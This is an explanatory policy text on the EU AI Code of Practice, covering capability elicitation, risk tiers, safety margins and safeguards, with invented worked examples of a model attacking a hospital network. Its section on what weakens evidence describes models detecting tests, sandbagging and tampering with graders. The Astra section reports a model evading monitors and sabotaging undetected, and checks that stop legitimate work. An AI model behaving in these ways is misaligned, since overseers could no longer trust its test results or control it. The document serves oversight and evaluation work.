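A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers did not bring the ability out. Elicitation is meant to prevent the second kind of failure. Testers might improve the instructions, give the model more time to reason, connect it to software tools or train it further on the task. They may also build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, act, check the result and try again.

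Under the Code, testers must get at least as much out of the model as the people in the scenario could. If the five criminals could connect the model to standard hacking tools, a test without those tools is inadequate. Testers must also test the model in the way the provider expects customers to use it. A provider that plans to sell a coding assistant that works unsupervised for hours cannot rely on tests of single replies in a chat window.

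Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. If a model refuses to write attack code, the test does not show whether it could. Companies therefore often test a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse, and the Code refers to such versions when it describes the access testers need. The signatory then tests the safeguards separately, including against people who try to defeat them. In the Model Report, it compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

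The number of attempts a model gets strongly affects its measured success rate. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts. If it gets five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can retry without consequences, but 20% is the better estimate if the first mistake would set off an alarm.

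Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight companies with the Code's requirement. The practices it records include flexible limits on how much text a model may generate in cyber tests, and results over five attempts in chemical and biological tests. Companies should publish such details with every score, because a low score obtained with little effort is weak evidence of safety.

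### A worked example of cyber offence

The developer of Model B wants to estimate the risk in the hospital scenario. All the figures in this example are invented.

The developer begins with risk modelling, setting out the path from the model to the harm. The criminals must enter a hospital's network, gain administrator privileges, disable the backups and then lock the main systems, and the attack fails if any step fails. The developer builds a test network where an attack requires all four steps, and has the helpful-only version of Model B attack it ten times with the tools the criminals could obtain.

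The model gets into the network in all ten runs and gains administrator access in eight. It disables the backups in five runs and completes the attack in three. These intermediate results show which step is hardest for the model and where a small improvement would matter most.

The headline success rate of 30% comes from only ten runs. Its 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty due to chance, extends from about 7% to 65%. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would be about 21% to 40%. A result of no successes in ten runs is also uncertain, because a model that truly succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten runs in about one of every eighteen tests.

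A more serious problem with the test is that nobody was defending the network. The developer adds alarms and a simulated security team and runs the attack 100 more times. The model now succeeds six times, which gives an interval of roughly 2% to 13%. Real hospitals differ from the simulation, but the new result is a better starting point than 30%.

The developer now needs figures that model tests cannot provide. Police records and interviews with experts suggest about 20 serious attempts a year, of which 1% succeed without the model. The experts think up to three times as many criminals might try if attacks became easier. They estimate that a successful attack would cause between €50 million and €200 million in damage.

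| Quantity | Without Model B | With Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 20 | 20 to 60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% to 13% |
| Expected successful attacks a year | 0.2 | 0.4 to 7.8 |
| Damage from each successful attack | €50 million to €200 million | €50 million to €200 million |
| Expected damage a year | €10 million to €40 million | €20 million to €1.56 billion |

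The expected number of successful attacks per year is the yearly number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success. Multiplying this by the damage from each attack gives the expected yearly damage. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 18% without the model and between 33% and almost 100% with it.

The highest estimate of yearly damage with Model B is 78 times the lowest. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. A full probability distribution would give a narrower one. If the developer ran the attack 1,000 times and saw 60 successes, the interval for the success rate would shrink to about 5% to 8%, but the highest damage estimate would still be about 19 times the lowest, because more testing wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about criminals and hospitals.

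The Code does not require such numbers. A signatory may express its estimate as a score such as "moderate", as a matrix that combines probability with impact, or as a probability distribution. Verbal scores are quicker to produce and avoid false precision. But two companies can mean different things by "moderate", and a company can keep using the same word as its model becomes more capable. A developer that gives even rough numbers has to reveal its assumptions, such as the threefold increase in attempts, so the AI Office can question them.

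The developer would then repeat the estimate with its safeguards in place and compare the result with its risk tiers, the levels it defined in advance to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

### When a benchmark and a trial disagree

Two reasonable methods of measuring biological risk can give very different results. A written benchmark, for example, might test whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. A model that does better than trained biologists on this test might seem able to turn a novice into a competent biologist.

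A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether access to mid-2025 models made 153 novices more successful in the laboratory. Access did not clearly improve their success, although models of that period did well on written biology tests.

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A benchmark supplies a well-written question, while a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately and recognise a good answer. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which people acquire slowly even with excellent advice. The trial is therefore the better guide to scenarios involving untrained attackers, though the benchmark may be better for those involving trained scientists who lack one piece of specialist knowledge.

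A trial of this size can also miss a real effect. If 75 people had a model and 75 did not, and 10% of those without it completed the task, a model that doubled the success rate to 20% would produce no statistically significant difference more than half the time. A doubling could matter a great deal for a biological weapon. A finding of no clear effect therefore does not rule out a real one, and a result for mid-2025 models is weak evidence about much stronger ones.

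When methods give different results, the Code requires a signatory to take all the information it has gathered into account, so it should not simply choose the more reassuring result. In its estimate, the signatory should explain why the methods disagree and which scenario each one informs. If the disagreement remains, the signatory has to treat it as uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

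### Independent external evaluators

So far the company has been examining its own product, which it wants to sell, so the Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, between 62% and 87% agreed, depending on the risk, that third-party audits before release would be effective.

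An evaluator must know the subject, have experience of testing models and be able to keep information secure. It must also be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the signatory. Independence is hard to apply as a condition when the signatory pays for the evaluation. A firm that earns most of its income from a single AI company may be more reluctant to displease it than a firm with fifty clients would be.

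The AI Office is trying to make these conditions more precise. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, participants welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns. Their suggestions included clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change, so evaluators do not yet have a settled standard to meet.

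Under the Code, external evaluators should receive adequate access, information, time and computing resources. Beyond the public version of the model, access and information can include the version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and technical details of its internal workings. At least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. The signatory may not store or analyse the tests without express permission from the evaluators, which among other things prevents it from training the model to pass them.

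The word "adequate" is open to interpretation. A company may say, sometimes rightly, that wider access would expose its trade secrets or make the model easier to steal. But an evaluator who has two days with a heavily protected model can do little more than confirm that the safeguards work on ordinary requests.

One of the two exceptions to the requirement applies when the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. The signatory can then continue, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

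The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must be a model that the signatory knows in detail, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. It must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have been through the full assessment. The new model must meet these conditions:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the risk could come about.
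- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences that do not materially increase the risk.
- The signatory knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

This is sensible for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, because a second full examination would probably find nothing new. It should rarely help a company's new leading model, which is normally better than the last one. However, if each model became the reference for its successor, small increases could add up to a large one, and the Code does not expressly rule this out. An attentive regulator would compare the newest model with the oldest reference as well as the latest.

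The AI Office's first formal requests for information, in late August 2026, covered independent external evaluations along with safety, security and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). A signatory that relies on an exception to external evaluation should therefore expect to have to prove that the exception applies. The Code already requires a written justification in the Model Report.

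The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", a closer form of scrutiny. Embedded evaluators are independent of the provider but have access similar to an employee's to its internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could see how a company trains and uses a model before release, which a short test of the finished product cannot show.

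Long contact with a company may also lead evaluators to share the views of its staff, or to avoid criticism for fear of losing access. The Commission's questions for the workshop reflect these concerns, and include whether individual evaluators should rotate, when a provider may delay or redact a report, and how to resolve disputes over the scope of the work. The Code does not currently require embedded evaluation.

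### What weakens the evidence

Even a careful evaluation can mislead, and some of the reasons become more important as models improve.

The simplest problem is that a test becomes too easy. Once every new model scores close to 100%, the test is saturated and can no longer show which model is more capable. A low score on a test of basic skills can be evidence that a model is not dangerous. A score near the maximum provides no such evidence, and it does not show how far the model's abilities extend beyond the test. The provider then needs harder tests or experiments in more realistic settings.

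The Code does not mention saturation by name, but an obsolete test is hard to describe as state of the art. A signatory must also update its Model Report if better methods or other developments materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code requires comparisons with human performance where available, which help to interpret high scores.

Some models can detect that they are being tested, because tests often have telltale features such as an unusually tidy set of files or a company with an obviously invented name. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results don't predict how it will behave for customers. It might follow instructions more carefully than usual, or it might "sandbag", the term researchers use for performing worse than it can.

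A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. This is a particular problem for tests of loss of control, because the behaviour being tested includes evading human oversight. Under the Code, deception includes detecting an evaluation and underperforming on it, and signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of this. They could make the test more realistic, train the model further to see whether hidden ability appears, or check whether its behaviour changes when they remove the features that reveal the test. None of these methods proves that the model has shown everything it can do.

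Cheating can produce errors in the opposite direction. A model that is supposed to repair a program might instead alter the software that grades its work, or find the answers in a folder left accessible by mistake. Its score then overstates its skill at the intended task. Testers who simply delete the invalid runs may lose important evidence, since a model that breaks a test's rules to reach its goal may do the same in real use.

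The Code's definition of internal validity includes detailed inspection of what the model did, though the Code does not treat cheating as a separate problem. A signatory must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to reliably find occasional cheating. If a model cheats in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will show it. The AI Office can ask for more, and should when a result is surprisingly good.

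To detect either sandbagging or cheating, testers often read the model's chain of thought, the text that many models write while working through a problem. A model may write that it seems to be in a test, or that it has found the answers. This evidence is useful as long as the text is readable and reflects what determines the model's behaviour. But training may make the text shorter and stranger, a model may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and developers who penalise suspicious reasoning may teach the model to leave it out.

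Under the Code, evaluators can receive the model's chain of thought where appropriate. The Code also treats legible reasoning that represents the model's inner workings as one sign of a valid evaluation. If a new model's reasoning has become less legible, the signatory should explain this kind of change to the AI Office in the Model Report. The Code does not forbid releasing such a model, but the provider has less evidence that its other tests are sound and should be less confident in its risk estimate.

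Finally, a correct result can go out of date. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that a model's risks stay fairly stable after release. That assumption is doubtful for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A customer can make an unchanged model much more capable by connecting it to new tools or letting it run for longer.

The Code allows for this better than the Act does. It requires signatories to consider the tools and computing power that customers can reasonably be expected to use, and to update the Model Report when a change in either undermines the case for accepting the risk. But a provider may not know how thousands of customers have set up its model, and it can test only the setups it knows about or can foresee.

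## How does a provider decide whether a risk is acceptable?

After estimating a model's risk, a company still has to decide whether that risk is low enough to release the model. Neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure for how much risk is too much. Commitment 4 of the Code leaves this decision to the signatory, which must write down its limits, justify them, apply them with a safety margin and act on the result (reproduced in Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online copy).

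### Risk tiers

For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory defines risk tiers, which are levels of risk based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable. A tester can check whether a model "completes an attack on a defended test network in at least 15% of runs", but "can help with cyber-attacks" is too vague. A signatory may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or the expected harm. It may use criteria other than tiers only if tiers do not suit the risk, and never for the four risks that every signatory must assess.

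Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the model's safeguards as well as the tier it reaches. In its Framework, the signatory describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, so a very capable model with strong safeguards may be acceptable even if a weaker model without safeguards is not.

At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities, so the company has to say in advance what it would do if its next model were more dangerous. The company must also estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, giving either a range of dates or a probability distribution.

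The signatory then has to explain why its use of the tiers keeps both each risk and the overall risk acceptable. The overall risk is harder to judge. If four independent risks each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 3.9%. A company might accept each risk separately but not all four together. The Code does not provide a method for combining them.

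### The safety margin

A model that scores just below a tier may belong in it, so the signatory has to leave a margin. Under the Code, the margin must allow for changes in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation, and the chance that people will bypass the safeguards. If outsiders regularly elicit stronger capabilities from a signatory's models than its own testers did, the margin should be wider.

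The Code requires the safety margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not specify its size. A wider margin makes sense for irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen. The Code's recitals also call for the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, so a company should not treat missing evidence as reassuring.

### A worked example

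The developer defines four tiers for cyber offence before it tests Model B. The figures are invented, as in the hospital scenario. The success rate is the share of runs in which the helpful-only version completes an attack on the defended test network.

| Tier | Success rate | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% | Routine monitoring for misuse |
| 2 | 5% to below 15% | Filters that block requests for attack code |
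| 3 | 15% to below 50% | Safeguards that keep the success rate below 2% when skilled testers try to defeat them |
| 4 | 50% or more | No general release |

Model B succeeded in 6 of 100 runs. A score of 6% puts it in Tier 2, but the developer has yet to add its margin. To allow for chance, it replaces the score with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which is 12.6%. It also knows that outside researchers with better scaffolding raised its previous model's success rate on the same test from 8% to 12%, an increase of half. It therefore multiplies by 1.5:

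12.6% × 1.5 = 18.9%

The developer now has to treat Model B as a Tier 3 model, but it has built only the filters that Tier 2 requires. When skilled testers try to bypass these filters, the model completes the attack in 9 of 300 runs. This 3% rate is over the 2% limit even without a margin, so the developer cannot launch the model as planned.

The developer adds identity checks for customers who want help with security work, along with a system that suspends suspicious accounts. In a new test, none of 300 runs succeeds. The upper end of the confidence interval is 1.2%, or 1.8% after multiplying by 1.5, and the developer concludes that the cyber risk is acceptable. It still has to reach the same conclusion about the other risks and the overall risk.

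This conclusion depends on the safeguards continuing to work. If someone publishes a reliable way to bypass them, the success rate could rise to that of the unprotected model. The developer must describe any such foreseeable conditions in its Model Report, because they would invalidate its reasons for going ahead.

The 2% limit itself is open to dispute. At 60 serious attempts a year, the highest estimate in the hospital scenario, it would allow 1.2 successful attacks a year. That is six times the 0.2 expected without the model, and the damage could reach €240 million. The developer can say that this is a worst case, but a hospital manager might object that nobody consulted the hospitals about the limit.

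### What happens if the risk is not acceptable

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with the development, release or use of a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Because the measure covers development, it can stop a training run as well as a launch.

If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must reduce them to an acceptable level before it proceeds. It must keep the model off the market, restrict access, or withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the whole assessment to check that they work.

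The same applies if the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Suppose the developer of Model B plans to connect it to new hacking tools in September and expects the model's success rate to triple. The developer cannot rely on a favourable result from July and wait to see what happens.

The rule does not always require a complete pause. For example, a company could offer the model only to vetted security teams if the risk from that limited release is acceptable.

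### OpenAI's framework and GPT-6 Astra

Several companies had voluntary policies of this kind before the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists one each for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, five of the eight companies it compares.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior OpenAI staff, recommends which safeguards the company needs.

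In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its unreleased model Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary but described more urgent work on safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI acted before it was sure, which resembles applying a safety margin.

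On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI believed that, when suitably equipped, the model could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Under OpenAI's policy, as under the Code, a model's danger level determines which safeguards it needs, so a company can release a model that has reached the highest level. The release was consistent with both documents if the safeguards reduced the risk far enough, but neither OpenAI's standard of "sufficiently minimized" nor the Code's standard of "acceptable" comes with a figure.

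Because OpenAI has signed the Code, its Framework must include a cyber tier that Astra has not yet reached. Astra is already at Critical, the higher of the two levels in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would therefore have to describe an even more dangerous cyber capability, and the safeguards it would require, while still learning how to manage Astra's.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI. One executive justified the change by saying that unilateral commitments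 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. From the second version on, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, contains a narrower promise. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.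 Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit to it.

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, partly because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. On balance, they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could lead to costly safeguards or a pause.

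The Code creates the same incentive, because the developer of Model B could have stayed in Tier 2 and avoided the expense of Tier 3 by using a smaller margin. The AI Office therefore has good reason to look closely at models that end up just below a tier.

### Does a conditional pause fit the Code?

A promise to pause only while ahead of competitors does not meet the Code's requirement. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that finds its model's risks unacceptable may not proceed, even if it expects a less careful competitor to release a more dangerous model.

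However, competitors' models can legitimately affect the estimate of the risk, and the Code lists the capabilities of other models among the information a signatory might gather. If criminals can already download a free model that is as good as Model B at hacking hospitals, releasing Model B may cause few additional attacks. But if every company reasons this way, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

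Anthropic's policy allows this kind of argument, which the company calls marginal risk analysis. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's Risk Report must be approved by the board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The policy also requires Anthropic to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Measure 4.1 of the Code does not mention benefits. A signatory could try to include them in its criteria, but it would have to show how a model's usefulness to some people makes its danger to others acceptable.

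Whether Anthropic breaches the Code would depend on what it does with a particular model and what it has told the AI Office, not on its having such a policy. The policy is voluntary, and the company says it will use separate documents where regulatory requirements go further or differ.

The Code also partly addresses the worry about competitors, because every signatory to the Safety and Security chapter accepts the same rule on not proceeding. However, the rule binds only signatories, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, as CSET notes. Article 55 still requires Meta to mitigate systemic risks, but a company that stays out of the EU market has no such duty.

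### The documents companies prepare for the EU

Anthropic's closest public document to an EU Framework is its Frontier Compliance Framework. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presents it as the company's way of complying with the Californian law "and other regulatory requirements". In its post on version 3.0 of the scaling policy, Anthropic mentions the EU's Code among the requirements it addresses through public documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework.

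The compliance framework has tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control. The scaling policy could not replace it, because version 3.4 has no thresholds for cyber offence or for radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code also requires tiers for harmful manipulation, but neither the policy's thresholds nor Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework mentions it, so Anthropic would have to cover that risk elsewhere.

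A company with separate documents for its voluntary policy and for the regulator might apply a different standard in each. It might make the real decision under the voluntary policy and then write a justification for the regulator. The AI Office can look for signs of this, because the Model Report must describe how the company decided to proceed. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge in its public Risk Reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms. If it did so for a model whose risks it had called acceptable in the Model Report, it would need to explain the apparent inconsistency.

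OpenAI, too, may give the AI Office a Framework that differs from its public policy. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full Framework within five business days of its confirmation. The public may see much less because, as CSET points out, signatories need to publish summaries only under limited conditions.

### Should providers set their own limits?

The main objection to Commitment 4 is that the company that profits from a release decides how much danger other people should accept. CSET observed in 2025 that almost no AI company had defined what level of risk it considered acceptable, and warned that commercial interests could make companies less cautious. A company could set a generous limit, meet it easily, and still comply with the letter of Commitment 4.

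Setting limits in advance helps, as CSET argues, because it makes a company's risk tolerance harder to change when a launch is near. A signatory must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. But the Code allows later updates and sets no minimum interval between an update and a launch. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision can be reasonable because tests and models change quickly, but limits that a company can revise this often constrain it only weakly.

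The AI Office can review a signatory's reasoning. The signatory has to justify its risk tiers in the Framework and its decision in the Model Report, including the safety margin it used. It must also explain the reasons for each Framework update in a changelog. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office does not have to accept a limit just because the company wrote it down beforehand.

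Review by the AI Office works best when a company has broken its own rule or ignored its own evidence. If the developer of Model B had left out the factor of 1.5 despite knowing what outside researchers did with its previous model, the AI Office could point to a specific failure. It would have a harder case against a company that reports everything accurately but tolerates more risk than others do, because no official figure defines how much risk is acceptable.

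The AI Office can compare the Frameworks of all the signatories, and the Code requires each to be state of the art. If most companies restrict a model at a 15% success rate and one waits until 40%, that company should have to explain why. Without such comparisons, the least cautious company can choose its own threshold while the most cautious bears the highest costs.

A lack of time and staff limits what review can achieve. A Model Report may reach the AI Office on launch day, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions, so reviewers may not raise serious questions until customers already have the model. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

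A fixed legal limit would not necessarily be better, because a success rate on one test network means little once the test is out of date, and companies know more about their models than legislators do. It would be more practical for the AI Office to publish minimum tiers for the most serious risks, starting with biological weapons, and let companies justify any departure from them.

### Turning tiers into decisions

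A company that wants to follow Commitment 4 faithfully may still not know how, because the Code sets out in some detail what a decision must contain but gives little guidance on how to get from a test result to a yes or a no. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), which reviews more than 40 regulatory documents, criticises "insufficient operational guidance" for risk assessment despite detailed structural requirements. That criticism is not specific to Commitment 4, but it fits it well.

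In the Model B example, a second developer with the same score of 6% might decide that its elicitation was good enough and compare the score directly with the tiers. It would then place the model in Tier 2 and release it with filters alone. Both developers could call their margin "appropriate", and no one could tell from the Code's text which of them was right.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a template for companies that need to write a Framework. The August 2025 version (METR, 2025) has sections on risk acceptance and on estimated timelines for reaching higher tiers, with example wording and blank sections for companies to complete. The template is a useful start, but companies still have to decide for themselves how much harm is acceptable, such as how many successful attacks on hospitals.

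Some of the vagueness reflects the state of the science. Anthropic concedes in its scaling policy that it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the Code's demand for measurable tiers. A signatory that cannot name a decisive test can still choose a provisional one and widen its safety margin to account for the uncertainty.

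The AI Office could reduce the vagueness without setting a single limit for everyone. It could ask every signatory to use the upper end of the confidence interval, to base its allowance for weak elicitation on past errors, and to state how much expected harm its limit permits. A company can adopt these rules now, and it should write them into its Framework before it sees the test results and knows which rule would allow the launch.

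## What safety and security measures are required?

A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable has to reduce it before going ahead, as the developer of Model B did when it added identity checks and a system for suspending suspicious accounts. Commitment 5 of the Code covers safety mitigations, which limit the harm that people can do with a model or that the model can do by itself. It implements the duty to mitigate in Article 55(1)(b) of the Act. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which keep people from stealing the model or using it without permission, and implements the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d).

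Safety depends on security. Most safeguards run on the provider's own computers, so a thief who copies the model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without those safeguards.

### What makes a safeguard appropriate

Commitment 5 contains a single measure, in which Samwald and colleagues list eight kinds of safeguard as examples. A signatory may choose others, but its safeguards must suit the way it releases the model and withstand attempts to defeat them. Such attempts include jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model answers what it would normally refuse, and fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing.

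The more a release decision relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the signatory has to test it. The developer of Model B can launch only because none of 300 attacks got past its safeguards, so a quick check would not be enough. The developer must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The Model Report must describe every safeguard and its limitations.

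### Changing what the model knows and does

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it and clever prompts cannot extract it. But a capable model may infer the missing material from general science, and a user can paste it into a prompt or let the model search for it. Filtering is also difficult when the same material has both good and bad uses. A description of a software flaw, for instance, can help an engineer repair the flaw or a criminal exploit it. A developer who discovers a problem only after training may have to retrain the model.

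Refusal training teaches a model not to share knowledge it still has. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the model still did not refuse about one request in twelve. If an attacker tried ten such requests and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. The refusal rates are OpenAI's own, and an attacker would also have to get past its other safeguards.

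### Checking requests and answers

Classifiers are programs, often smaller AI models, that inspect users' requests and the model's replies. They can block an exchange even when a user has tricked the model. OpenAI also uses classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and it has improved its safeguards' ability to assess several conversations together. This matters because an attacker can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions across them.

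The main drawback of classifiers is false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests come from attackers, and that a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. It would flag 95 attacks and almost 10,000 legitimate requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be real. Blocking every flagged request will annoy many customers, but raising the threshold for a flag will miss more attacks.

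Companies therefore combine safeguards. If refusal training fails 8.5% of the time and the classifier misses 5% of attacks, only about 0.4% would get past both, provided the two fail independently. They may not, because an attacker who convincingly claims to be a hospital's security consultant could get past both. A signatory should test the safeguards together rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

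### Controlling who has access

With staged access, a provider first offers a model, or its most dangerous functions, to a small group and expands the group as it learns how people use them. This lets the provider correct problems while they affect few people. However, a small group of trusted users may not reveal what the wider public will try, and staging only delays the risks unless the provider uses the time to improve its safeguards.

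Customer checks help providers decide who gets access to a model. The news site Parameter reported that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme requires rigorous identity checks, and that the company planned to expand it from several hundred testers to thousands of security professionals. Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company also announced a specialised model for approved users only.

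An identity check shows who a customer is but not what the customer intends. Criminals can steal or buy a verified account, and a dishonest employee may work for a respectable company. Strict checks may also exclude people with a good reason to use the model, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used free software and has no employer to vouch for her. The Code mentions limiting access to "vetted users" but does not define vetting.

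Terms of use are a weaker control because they rely on customers to obey them. The Digital Omnibus introduced a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and its recitals list usage restrictions as one of several possible safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) infers that a provider relying on contractual terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. The same reasoning fits Commitment 5, although the ban does not concern systemic risk.

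### Limiting tools and autonomy

A model that can only write text needs a person to carry out its advice, but one with internet access, passwords and permission to run programs can cause harm directly. To reduce this risk, a provider can withhold tools, confine the model to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), limit how long it works, or require a person to approve important actions.

The Code's eight examples do not name such limits, but the limits are an obvious response because the Code treats tools and weak human oversight as sources of risk. However, they make the model less useful. People who have to approve every step may also soon stop reading what they approve, and a customer who buys access through a programming interface can connect tools the provider never intended.

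### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how these safeguards work together. OpenAI had judged that the model met the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability, and it wanted to guard against both misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

OpenAI gave different customers different cyber functions. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the widely released version can review code for security flaws and repair them, but it refuses advanced requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates how to attack a flaw. A small group of "alpha testers" has the full cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders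 cannot tell whether they include any European hospitals or power companies.

OpenAI also staged the release of the model as a whole. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is enough time to find an obvious fault but not to learn much about determined misuse.

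The restrictions are also a product decision. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it hopes to sell selected customers the function it withholds from the general public. The safeguard still serves a security purpose, because defenders need time to find and repair flaws before attackers can look for them with the same tool. But OpenAI has a commercial reason to let more customers in, and a cautious company would want evidence before each expansion. The Code's example of staged access links expansion to monitoring after release, so the AI Office could ask OpenAI what its monitoring had shown. The Model Report must also describe how the versions differ in safeguards and risks.

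OpenAI warned that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitoring system pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for developers who use the programming interface, the task stops. The general version's refusal to write exploits also makes it harder for defenders to check that a repair works.

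OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external work with tools, which its safety overview says comes at "significant compute cost". OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When instructed to evade OpenAI's monitors, Astra could underperform in tests without detection and sometimes escaped notice while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra respected safety restrictions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that it is less likely to misbehave, although monitoring is less likely to catch it if it does.

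### Who might steal a model

Under Commitment 6, a signatory first sets a Security Goal, which states which attackers the signatory intends to defend against. The Code names insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The signatory must consider the model's current and expected capabilities, since a more capable model is a more attractive target.

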